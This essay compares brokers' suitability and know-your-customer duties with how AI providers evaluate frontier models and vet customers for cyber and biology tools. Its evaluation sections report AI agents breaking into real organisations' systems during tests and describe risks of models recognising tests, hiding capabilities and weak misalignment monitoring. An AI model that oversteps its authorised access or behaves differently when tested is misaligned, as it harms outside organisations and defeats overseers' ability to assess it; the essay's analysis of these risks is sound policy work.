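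The sanctions came almost three years after the period they covered. The fines ranged from $1.5 million for UBS to $2.1 million for Wells Fargo, and the four firms also had to pay a combined $1.8 million in restitution to certain customers. The fines and restitution totaled $9.1 million, or about 34 cents for every $1,000 of the funds the firms had sold. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

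### L Bonds and the company behind them

The SEC brought its first case under Regulation Best Interest in June 2022, against Western International Securities, a brokerage in California, and five of its brokers. They had sold L Bonds, which were unrated and hard to resell, for GWG Holdings. GWG had started by buying life insurance policies from their owners and collecting the payouts when the insured people died. It later put much of its money into Beneficient, which provides cash to owners of hard-to-sell investments.

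GWG described the bonds as high-risk, illiquid and suitable only for people with substantial financial resources. According to the SEC's complaint, the brokers still sold $13.3 million of them between July 2020 and April 2021 to retail customers, many of whom lived on fixed incomes and had a moderate tolerance for risk. The SEC alleged that the brokers had not used reasonable diligence to understand the bonds' risks, rewards and costs, and that the firm lacked adequate policies for complying with the regulation. It asked the court for injunctions, civil penalties and the repayment of gains with interest. By the time it sued, GWG had missed payments in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in April, so customers had already learned of the risks.

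In either case, a broker could have discovered most of what mattered by reading the issuer's documents and doing some arithmetic. The L Bonds also show that a product can change while its name stays the same. A broker who studied them when GWG was mainly a life insurance business, and never looked again, would later have been giving customers an outdated description of the company.

### System cards and risk ratings

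A model provider learns what its model can do mainly through capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. It usually publishes a summary in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for its most capable general model at the time, covers much more than ability. OpenAI also tested whether users could trick the model into unsafe answers, how it handled health questions, how often it invented facts, whether it obeyed restrictions and whether monitors could follow its reasoning. The card includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

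Some companies convert the results into a risk rating with consequences for how they handle the model. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. For cybersecurity, the top rating is Critical and the one below it is High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical:

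- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working code to exploit them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

In August 2026, after a few days of striking test results on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability. It announced this conclusion the next day and paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

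On 5 November OpenAI released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, while staying within the limits that researchers set. According to OpenAI figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

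OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, as it had Astra, whereas it had rated its previous specialised model High. Yet Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, even though well-defended targets are central to the definition of Critical. OpenAI is most likely treating the rating as a precaution, as it did in August when it said only that it could not rule the level out. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, since underrating a model could do more damage than overrating it. But a regulator or customer should not treat the rating as a measure of what the model has been shown to do.

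### Why this evidence is weaker than a prospectus

A prospectus is the legal document in which an issuer describes an investment and its risks, and the issuer can be liable if it is misleading. Much of it describes features that were designed into the investment. For example, a fund's managers may set it up to double the daily return of an index, and anyone can work out the consequences. A frontier model's abilities, by contrast, emerge during training rather than being specified, and the developer has to discover them afterwards by testing.

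The results are uneven, even across closely related tasks. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on specialised security work and making it refuse less often. The new model did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits (The Hacker News, 2026). It did worse than Sol when it had to search a codebase for flaws, prove that one was real and write a good report about it. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. The score may therefore reflect the model's writing more than its ability to find flaws, and a provider that relied on the score alone could underestimate the danger.

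Outside testers may also disagree with the developer. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, a security lab that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. A provider that vetted customers strictly for GPT-6 Cyber and lightly for Astra would be relying on a difference that Irregular found mainly on those long tasks.

Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on its hacking challenges rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Access rules based on the August score would have needed revision within three months. OpenAI reassesses its models often. After the Astra card of 3 September 2026, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, on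 26 October. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a change log and new cyber, biology and self-improvement assessments.

A model can become more dangerous without retraining. Developers surround a model with software, often called scaffolding, that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a failure. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding or new methods of attack may call for new safeguards even if the model stays the same. A test of the model alone would miss the danger that these changes add.

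Tests can also miss abilities because they are too easy. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. It also misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

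Ratings are also hard to interpret because the thresholds behind them are often vague. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The study scored companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practices. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic updated two before its August 2026 risk report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, so its ratings from different dates may not be comparable.

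### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside review can make up for some of these weaknesses. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of ends their developer did not intend. The report covers the models that existed on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they might use unnoticed. It then argues that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in many of the remaining cases.

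Anthropic also lists the argument's weak points. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do, a problem brokers don't face when they assess a leveraged fund.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported METR's best guess in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic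 had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For a suitability assessment, the reason a model's risk is low matters as much as the conclusion that it is low. If the model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards may be safe too. But a model's safety is little evidence about its successor when it depends on the model not being capable enough to cause harm. METR published its summary of tests on the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, seven weeks before the review of the July models appeared.

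Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their effort as relatively lightweight, and agreed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, an investor would probably not put much trust in an auditor whose client could suppress the audit.

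METR had far more access for its work on another part of the report, about AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and perhaps even a safety reason, but it leaves outsiders little means of checking the conclusions METR drew from its greater access.

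Anthropic's earlier report, the February 2026 edition, had fared worse. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A duty to have a reasonable basis requires a seller to show support for its claims about a product, even if those claims are correct.

### What to know first and when to look again

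A model provider cannot know everything a model might do, and a duty that demanded it would prevent any release. Brokers need only a reasonable basis, and an equivalent standard for AI would let a provider go ahead with known gaps if it had looked for them and allowed for them. Before offering a capability to anyone, the provider should know:

- what the model achieves at its best, with the tools customers will have and with any safeguards relaxed that they will be able to relax;
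- where the model fails, including the languages and settings in which its makers have not tested it (a good score on a general health test would not reveal that the clinic's agent misjudges messages in Portuguese);
- whether the model stays within its instructions when it could finish a task faster by breaking them;
- how well the safeguards withstand people who are trying to get around them;
- what the tests could not settle, who ran them and what those testers were not allowed to see or publish;
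- which customers, if any, would benefit enough to justify the remaining risk.

A one-off judgment like the broker's would work badly for AI, because the provider can change the product after the customer has bought it and serious faults can take months to surface. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

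These incidents taught Anthropic something about its models that its tests had not been designed to measure. Agents in OpenAI's test environments likewise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task in July 2026, and OpenAI drew on the incident for a new safety test. A provider should make a fresh assessment when:

- it releases a new version or trains the model further, even for a narrow purpose;
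- it gives the model new tools, more autonomy or weaker safeguards;
- a test result is well above what the last assessment assumed, as with Astra in August;
- the model causes harm or exceeds its authority, in testing or in use;
- someone discovers that an earlier test was faulty or that the model could tell it was being tested;
- an outside evaluator reaches a materially different conclusion;
- outsiders find a way to get much more out of the existing model;
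- a set period has passed without any of these events, since nobody may have noticed one.

A provider can match the size of the reassessment to the size of the change. If it gives the clinic's agent access to the appointment book, it could test that function and its effect on the nurse's workload without repeating every test of the underlying model. If the model became much better at writing attack code, the provider would need to do more, including deciding whether existing customers should keep access during the tests.

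## Establishing who the customer is and what they need

A provider that knows its model well still has to find out who wants to use it. Brokers have to do the same with every new customer, and they start by building a profile from the nine elements in FINRA's rule. For retail customers, the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on brokers' care obligations adds marital status and debts.

### Asking the customer

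A broker who asks for these facts and believes the answers has ordinarily used reasonable diligence, but FINRA makes some exceptions. The broker may not be able to rely on the answers alone if its questions were badly confusing or misleading, if the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or if other red flags suggest that the information may be wrong. The broker should also follow up on contradictory answers. If the retiree ticks both "preserve my savings" and "maximum growth" on her form, the broker should ask which she means.

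If the retiree refuses to say what she holds at another bank, her broker can't assume she has a comfortable reserve there, because FINRA forbids brokers to guess at missing information. The broker may still recommend something if what the broker does know gives a reasonable basis for it. A cautious bond fund might suit her whatever she holds elsewhere, but the case for anything riskier would depend on what she won't disclose. The SEC's staff say that a broker who lacks enough information should generally recommend nothing until the customer provides it. They also expect brokers to update a customer's profile when they have reason to believe it has changed, for example after a divorce or retirement.

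A model provider could adopt most of these duties unchanged. If a company applies for a model that writes attack code and doesn't explain how it will use the model, the provider shouldn't assume the purpose is harmless just because the company is well known. But applicants will lie to providers more often than customers lie to brokers. Brokers have some experience with false customer profiles too, although in a recent case the broker supplied the false information.

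### The broker who filled in the forms

FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Mark Sam Kolta* (2026) describes a firm that asked for all the right facts but received false ones. Kolta worked for National Securities Corporation. Between June 2014 and August 2015, four of his customers bought about $1.39 million of shares in a property trust. The shares were hard to sell because they didn't trade on any exchange. According to its prospectus, the trust had not yet bought any properties and its $25 share price was arbitrary.

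National had sensible safeguards. It barred brokers from recommending that a customer put more than 10 per cent of their investable assets into a single trust of this kind. An operations specialist, Jonathan Tortorici, compared each purchase form with the firm's account records. Kolta got around these safeguards by having customers sign blank forms and then telling a sales assistant which figures to enter.

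One customer, whom FINRA calls PV, was an administrative assistant at a law firm. When she told Kolta she didn't like signing blank forms, he replied that she had to trust him. In 2012 she had earned about $75,000 and had about $500,000 in assets apart from her home. National's forms listed her income as over $100,000, her net worth as $2 million and her investable assets as $1 million. Those figures allowed her to put $100,000 into one trust, while the limit based on her 2012 figures would have been $50,000 at most.

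Tortorici was comparing one set of Kolta's figures with another, so their agreement proved little. When National turned down a purchase, Kolta or his assistant raised the income or assets listed for the customer and submitted the papers again. The shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange in August 2020 and closed at $9.47 on 1 September 2021. In March 2026 FINRA's appeals body upheld Kolta's bar from the industry. The body limited its findings to the four customers who had testified, out of 16 in the complaint, and dropped an order that he hand over $297,823.

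Evidence is worth much more when it comes from a source the applicant doesn't control. Liars can use any explanation of a refusal to work out what to change, but honest applicants need the same explanation. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and suggests doing so if they have stronger evidence. That is fair to someone who forgot to attach a certificate, but a provider should keep the earlier applications, because a company that reports more staff or experience after each rejection is suspicious.

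### Why a large company should still answer questions

FINRA's exemption from the customer-specific assessment can apply to banks, insurers, registered investment companies, registered investment advisers, and any other person or organization with total assets of at least $50 million. Customers must also be able to evaluate the risks and affirm that they are exercising their own judgment.

The affirmation is fairly new. Under FINRA's older guidance, the broker worked out from the available information how far the customer was judging for itself. Now the customer has to say so. It can do this by phone, but silence isn't enough. The affirmation may cover one trade, one class of assets or everything the customer buys. Vendors soon began selling ready-made "Institutional Suitability Certificates". FINRA endorsed none of them and warned that a certificate would not protect a broker who had signs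 that the customer couldn't judge for itself.

A similar exemption would make sense for AI when the customer bears the loss. A national bank that wants a model to draft its advertisements has engineers who can compare products with little help from the provider. If the bank pays for a stronger model than it needs, the loss is its own.

The exemption would make no sense when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a chain of a hundred clinics buys the agent that misjudges messages in Portuguese. The chain's technology director may be an expert and may affirm that he is exercising independent judgment, but the patients have made no such affirmation. The chain's size only means the agent will misclassify more messages. A large company also has more employees who could misuse a powerful model or lose the password to it.

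Larger customers do have more to lose, and providers can use that by making them liable for misuse. The terms in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian-language version of its application form, require most customers to indemnify OpenAI if a third party makes it pay for harm caused by misuse of their access. A rich customer can afford to do this, but the indemnity protects OpenAI. A hospital that loses its records in an attack is no better off unless it can trace the attack and win a claim.

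AI companies ask more of institutions that want dangerous capabilities. Only organisations can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers for offensive security work. OpenAI runs its tiers through its Daybreak programme and warns customers that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first goes through a Know Your Business check, the corporate version of KYC. OpenAI then runs what it calls "eligibility and suitability checks".

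OpenAI considers factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Brokers do not ask whether a customer's investment will benefit other people. Asking about wider benefits is reasonable for a scarce and dangerous product, but it favours applicants whose work is already well known.

### Seven facts about an AI customer

Most of the nine elements in a broker's customer profile help to establish how much loss the customer can bear, whereas a profile for AI has to establish how much harm the customer might cause or fail to prevent. Suppose a security firm with six employees tests the clinic's network for weaknesses, and the extortionist claims to be one of the six. The firm's honest application and his false one might look almost the same.

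An identity check covers the applicant, the organisation and the connection between them. An extortionist can name a real firm and may even have a real passport, but he lacks permission to act for the firm, so the provider needs to check that permission most carefully.

The provider asks about the customer's purpose where a broker would ask about investment goals. "Cybersecurity" is too vague an answer, as "making money" would be for an investor. If the firm explains that it tests the clinic's patient portal every quarter and has to show which flaws an attacker could really exploit, the provider can decide how much access the work requires and later check whether the firm's use matches its explanation.

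A customer's expertise is like an investor's experience. A skilled tester is less likely to crash the clinic's systems by accident, but the provider should not treat skill as evidence of good intentions.

The provider needs to know who authorises each security test and what that person is entitled to authorise. The retiree's profile has no close equivalent, since her savings belong to her. The security firm, however, may attack the patient portal only because the clinic has agreed. If another company hosts the portal, the clinic's agreement may not be enough, because the clinic can't give permission for machines it doesn't control.

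Security controls determine how easily someone else could use the customer's access. If all six employees of an honest firm share one password, the extortionist can steal it instead of applying for access himself.

Supervision matters because a company applies for access, but individual people type the requests. When a trustee invests for a trust, FINRA says the broker should consider both the trustee's experience and the trust's goals, since the trustee makes the decisions but the trust bears the results. An AI provider should likewise look at both the organisation and the people who will use the model. The owner of a firm with six employees may notice if one of them starts probing a bank's systems. A company with thousands of employees needs to name the people who may use the model and assign someone to check on them.

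The provider also has to ask who receives the results. A report on the clinic's weaknesses helps the clinic repair them, but it would also show an attacker how to break in. The firm might share it with a subcontractor or an insurer, or build a product that lets its own customers query the model. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients.

Under FINRA's rules, a customer may have different profiles for different accounts, but the broker may not use facts from one account to justify a recommendation for another. Similarly, an AI provider should not rely on the good standing of a bank's security testers when it assesses the bank's marketing department. FINRA also lets a firm leave out a question for a whole category of customers if it documents why the question is irrelevant. For example, a broker needn't ask for a customer's age if the customer is a company, and an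 AI provider needn't ask who authorises network tests if the customer only wants help with a newsletter.

The facts will change after approval, as the firm hires people and wins new clients. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any material change. A false answer is a material breach of contract, so OpenAI has clear grounds to act once it discovers one, but the guarantee won't help it detect false answers.

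### What Anthropic asks applicants to prove

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires much more evidence as the access becomes more dangerous. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also verify the business. They must formally state that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and that, at least every seven days, they replace the keys their software uses to reach the model. From 15 December 2026 the authentication will have to resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys.

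According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the applicant needs an original government document with a photograph and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, digital IDs and employee badges are not acceptable. A badge would connect the applicant with an employer, but it is easy to fake. To establish that connection, Anthropic instead asks organisations to apply from an account at their own email domain and allows only an owner or administrator of the organisation's account to submit the application.

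For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants the organisation to attest to further controls, including company-owned devices and background checks. It then asks for evidence from outside. An established security firm needs one item from a short list:

- a listing as an organisation that may assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software flaws;
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams;
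- a recent CVE credit for discovering a flaw;
- a testing accreditation such as CREST or CHECK.

A smaller firm that has none of these can still apply, but it has to prove more. It must have been a registered business for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

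Companies that test their own systems must meet different requirements. They show that they run a serious security programme, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old. They give the testing team's name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They must also provide evidence of the team's work, which can be certificates, public research or a redacted internal report. Operators of critical infrastructure also provide a listing from their sector's registry.

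Anthropic prefers sources it can check for itself, such as a public registry or the page of the body that issued a certificate, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Kolta's forms illustrate the problem, because the person who wanted the approval had written everything on them.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | The applicant is probably the person named in the passport | Whether they work for the organisation, and what they intend |
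| Business registration | The company legally exists | Whether it does real work, and whether it approved this application |
| Description of the work | What the applicant has promised to do | Whether any of it is true |
| Attested security controls | The organisation accepts responsibility for having them | Whether they exist and work |
| Accreditation or registry listing | An outside body has recognised the organisation | Whether its current staff are honest and competent |
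| Testers' certificates | Those people once passed a test of skill | Whether they still work there, and how they use the skill |
| Redacted report or client reference | The firm has probably done similar work recently | Whether the client is genuine, and what the redactions hide |

The evidence is strongest on identity and skill and weakest on purpose, supervision and who receives the results, where Anthropic depends mostly on what applicants tell it. An established firm could support its application with a single CVE credit, which shows that the firm found a flaw but not that it asks permission before it attacks. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from applicants who have identified themselves truthfully.

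### Asking a scientist's institution

Biologists have been working on the same problem for AI tools that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each. Carter and Butchello wrote it for NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and security experts.

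Anyone may download a level 1 tool. For level 2, the developer checks the user's email address or phone number and confirms a connection to a relevant institution or group. Level 3 users also need a reason for using the tool. The developer might hold a video call or check government ID, then look for publications or conference talks that show the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, which would include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested in the laboratory, users need a specific project. The developer might ask for grant documents or contact a second person at the institution who knows about the project.

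These requirements apply to people who receive the whole model. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets users send it requests, Carter and Butchello would apply the checks from one level down. The developer can monitor use of a hosted model and cut users off, but it can't take back a downloaded copy.

The grant documents would be a useful addition to Anthropic's list. Unlike an applicant's own description, they show that someone else has examined the project and thought it worth funding, though they don't show that the scientist will keep to it. A call to a colleague can expose an impostor, unless the colleague is lying too. Companies that make DNA to order already go further for their riskiest orders, often asking for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

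Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would hand most of the vetting to the institutions. They argue that current methods can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so it is better to ask whether the user is trustworthy. Their proposal has three tiers, which in this case are layers of protection that apply to the same user:

- The researcher's institution checks the person and the project, and vouches for both.
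- The company hosting the tool screens the designs that it produces.
- The company also looks for patterns of use over time that don't fit the declared research.

In the first layer, a scientist applies to their own university or laboratory rather than to the host. The host keeps a list of trusted institutions and admits the people they endorse. It also turns away anyone who is on a government list of sanctioned people or terrorist organisations, or who has been convicted under biological weapons laws. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool could lose access for everyone who works there. Hosts could also share lists of those they have excluded.

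A university knows its staff better than an AI company does. It has interviewed them, and its biosafety committee may have reviewed their experiments. But it also wants its scientists to have the best tools, just as Kolta wanted his customers' purchases to go through. The threat of losing access is supposed to outweigh this. It may work on a small institute, but a host would hesitate to cut off thousands of researchers at a major university because of one bad endorsement. Feldman and colleagues propose a design but report no trial of it, so they can't show how often institutions would check.

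### Impostors, insiders and front companies

Anyone who wants access badly enough can forge documents, steal a login or set up a company for the purpose. Providers can make forgery fairly difficult by confirming each document with whoever issued it. Theft is harder to prevent at the application stage because a thief who takes over an approved account doesn't need to apply, so the profile should include the security controls. OpenAI goes further than an attestation for individuals who want its lower tier, requiring them to register a physical security key with their account.

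A front company is a more serious problem because its documents are genuine. The extortionist could register a firm, wait a year, hire two certified testers and do some honest work for a client. He would then have everything Anthropic asks of a small firm. This would take time and money and leave records for the police, which might deter a lone criminal. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme wouldn't stop a well-resourced government that sets up front institutions, and that an insider with a real post could do legitimate research while slowly learning how to cause harm.

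The best reply to this objection is that providers shouldn't rely on vetting alone to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. Vetting keeps out careless and impatient criminals and makes the rest easier to trace, but passing it is a poor reason to exempt someone from every other safeguard.

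### The privacy of honest applicants

Providers collect sensitive information from everyone who applies in order to catch the few who lie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, covers government IDs, selfies and templates of facial geometry. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes some users' objections to the checks. These users have reason to worry, because customers can't change their faces if the data is stolen, as they could a password.

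Anthropic replies that it collects the minimum it needs and doesn't train models on the data. An outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems but means customers have to trust two companies.

For some applicants, the description of their work is more sensitive than their passport. One of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said that scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A security firm may have promised its clients never to reveal that it works for them. Redacted reports help with this, but they are harder to check. A provider could also have a reviewer look at a document and record only the result, so a later leak would reveal much less.

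The stronger defence of these checks is that few people need to go through them. Anthropic's ordinary models will review code and fix known flaws without cyber verification. A provider would find it much harder to justify asking for a passport from everyone who wanted help with a letter.

### Applicants without the right papers

Vetting also excludes honest people whose work nobody has certified. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A good laboratory in a poor country may lack the grants, publications and biosafety committee that a university in a rich country can show, even though it may be the laboratory closest to the next outbreak.

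Anthropic's rules have a similar effect. A skilled tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access, because individuals may apply only for Defense Access and a small firm needs two certified testers. A new company has to wait until it is a year old. The identity check accepts documents from most but not all countries, and it doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, which may be all a displaced person has.

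Feldman and colleagues answer that someone with no institution and no laboratory has little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. They would let institutions sponsor independent researchers, and they treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That inference seems wrong, because a university gains little from sponsoring an outsider and could lose its own access if that person misbehaves, so it may refuse people it has no doubts about. Their main argument is also weaker for cybersecurity, where one person with a laptop can find and report a serious flaw.

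Providers have tried to help with money. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* subsidises access for critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and volunteer maintainers of open-source software. The credits accompany a wider $1 billion commitment that prioritises defenders with few resources, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. A subsidy helps a rural water company that can't afford the model, but it doesn't help a tester who has the money and lacks accreditation.

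Other kinds of proof would help that tester more. Carter and Butchello would accept a reasonable explanation when the usual criteria don't settle the matter, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make the judgment instead of an automated check. A reviewer could speak to a former client or set the applicant a practical test. This takes longer and costs more, and dishonest applicants will also look for the exceptions. The provider can limit that danger by starting applicants admitted this way on a hosted model with most safeguards in place. Anthropic already does something like this. While it reviews the rest of the evidence from applicants for a higher tier, it gives them any lower tier they qualify for.

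Providers also make mistakes. OpenAI has apologised for an error that disrupted some users' Daybreak access. It said users who had been asked to verify again must reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

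## Matching customers to access tiers

After learning who an applicant is and what work they do, a provider has to decide how much access to give them. US brokers must make a similar decision before a customer may trade options, even if the customer wants no advice.

### Approval to trade options

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. A call is a right to buy, a put is a right to sell, and one contract normally covers 100 shares. Suppose the retiree pays $200 for a call on 100 shares at $50 each. If the price stays below $50, she loses only the $200. Now suppose she writes (sells) the same call without owning the shares, which brokers call uncovered writing. She receives $200, but if the price rises to $90, she has to buy the shares for $9,000 and hand them over for $5,000, so she loses $3,800 overall. Her possible loss is unlimited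 because a share price has no upper limit. If she already owned the 100 shares, her position would be covered because she could hand those over.

FINRA's *2360. Options* bars a firm from accepting an options order until it has approved the customer's account for options trading. The firm has to try to learn at least the customer's goals, job, income, net worth, savings, family situation, age and investment experience. A qualified supervisor then approves or rejects the account in writing. Within 15 days of approval, the firm sends the customer the facts it relied on so that she can correct them. If she doesn't reply, the firm may treat them as verified.

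These requirements also cover customers who choose all their own trades, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15* reminded firms when many new customers were opening such accounts. The firm must decide whether options are "appropriate" for the customer, a standard FINRA considers comparable to suitability. It is therefore much stricter than the European appropriateness test, which leaves out the customer's finances. The American approach draws heavily on a 1978 study for the SEC, which recommended that firms collect enough information to support a suitability decision. For decades, US brokerage has thus had a form of suitability assessment that applies when a customer seeks access, even if the firm recommends nothing.

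A firm can approve a customer for some types of options trading and not others. FINRA's examples are buying puts and calls, writing covered calls, uncovered writing, and spreads, which combine several options. A firm may also set dollar limits. It has to consider all the trading that an approval allows. If the retiree wants to buy a single put but the firm approves her for everything, she could start writing uncovered calls the next week.

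A firm that lets customers write uncovered options must also have written criteria for judging who is suited to it, set a minimum amount of equity for the account, and give the customer a special risk statement. A designated supervisor may approve someone who doesn't meet the criteria, but has to record the reasons.

AI providers could borrow two of these ideas with little change. A security firm may apply for a tier to test one clinic's patient portal, but the tier will also let it write attack code for other purposes. The provider should therefore ask whether it would trust the firm with everything the tier allows. If a provider makes exceptions for applicants without the usual documents, a named person should approve each exception and record the reason.

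### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood is an online broker that offers commission-free trading through a mobile app. In 2021 FINRA fined it $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. This was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered.

FINRA found that Robinhood had failed to exercise due diligence on options customers since it began offering options in December 2017. The firm relied on algorithms that its staff called "option account approval bots", with limited oversight by supervisors. The bots often approved customers who gave inconsistent or illogical answers. As a result, Robinhood approved thousands of people who didn't meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs.

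FINRA also found that Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information about matters such as how much cash they had and whether they could trade with borrowed money. One customer who had turned borrowing off took his own life in June 2020, and left a note saying he was confused about how he could have borrowed to buy securities. Robinhood's systems also shut down on 2 and 3 March 2020, when prices were moving sharply. More than $7 million of the restitution was for customers the firm had misinformed and more than $5 million was for those affected by the outages, so little or nothing can have been left for customers whose only complaint was that Robinhood should not have approved them. The firm neither admitted nor denied the charges.

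Massachusetts had brought its own case in 2020. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint*, about 68 per cent of the customers Robinhood had approved for options trading in the state reported limited or no investment experience. That figure doesn't prove the approvals were wrong, since a beginner can buy a cheap option and lose only what she paid. Robinhood's approval of 340 customers with no investment experience and no completed trades is stronger evidence against it, because its own policy required either some experience or four completed trades.

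The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), which settled the case, gives more detail on what the bots accepted. Robinhood approved customers with a low tolerance for risk, and customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options, which would mean they had started before they turned 18. It also approved people it had rejected, often only minutes earlier, without further inquiry.

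A qualified supervisor had approved the automated process that approved customers, and staff reviewed the resulting accounts through limited spot checks. A firm with many small accounts has an incentive to work this way. Robinhood approved about 71,744 Massachusetts residents for options trading during part of the period, and its median account held only about $240. Spending ten minutes on each approval would have taken one supervisor nearly six years of full-time work.

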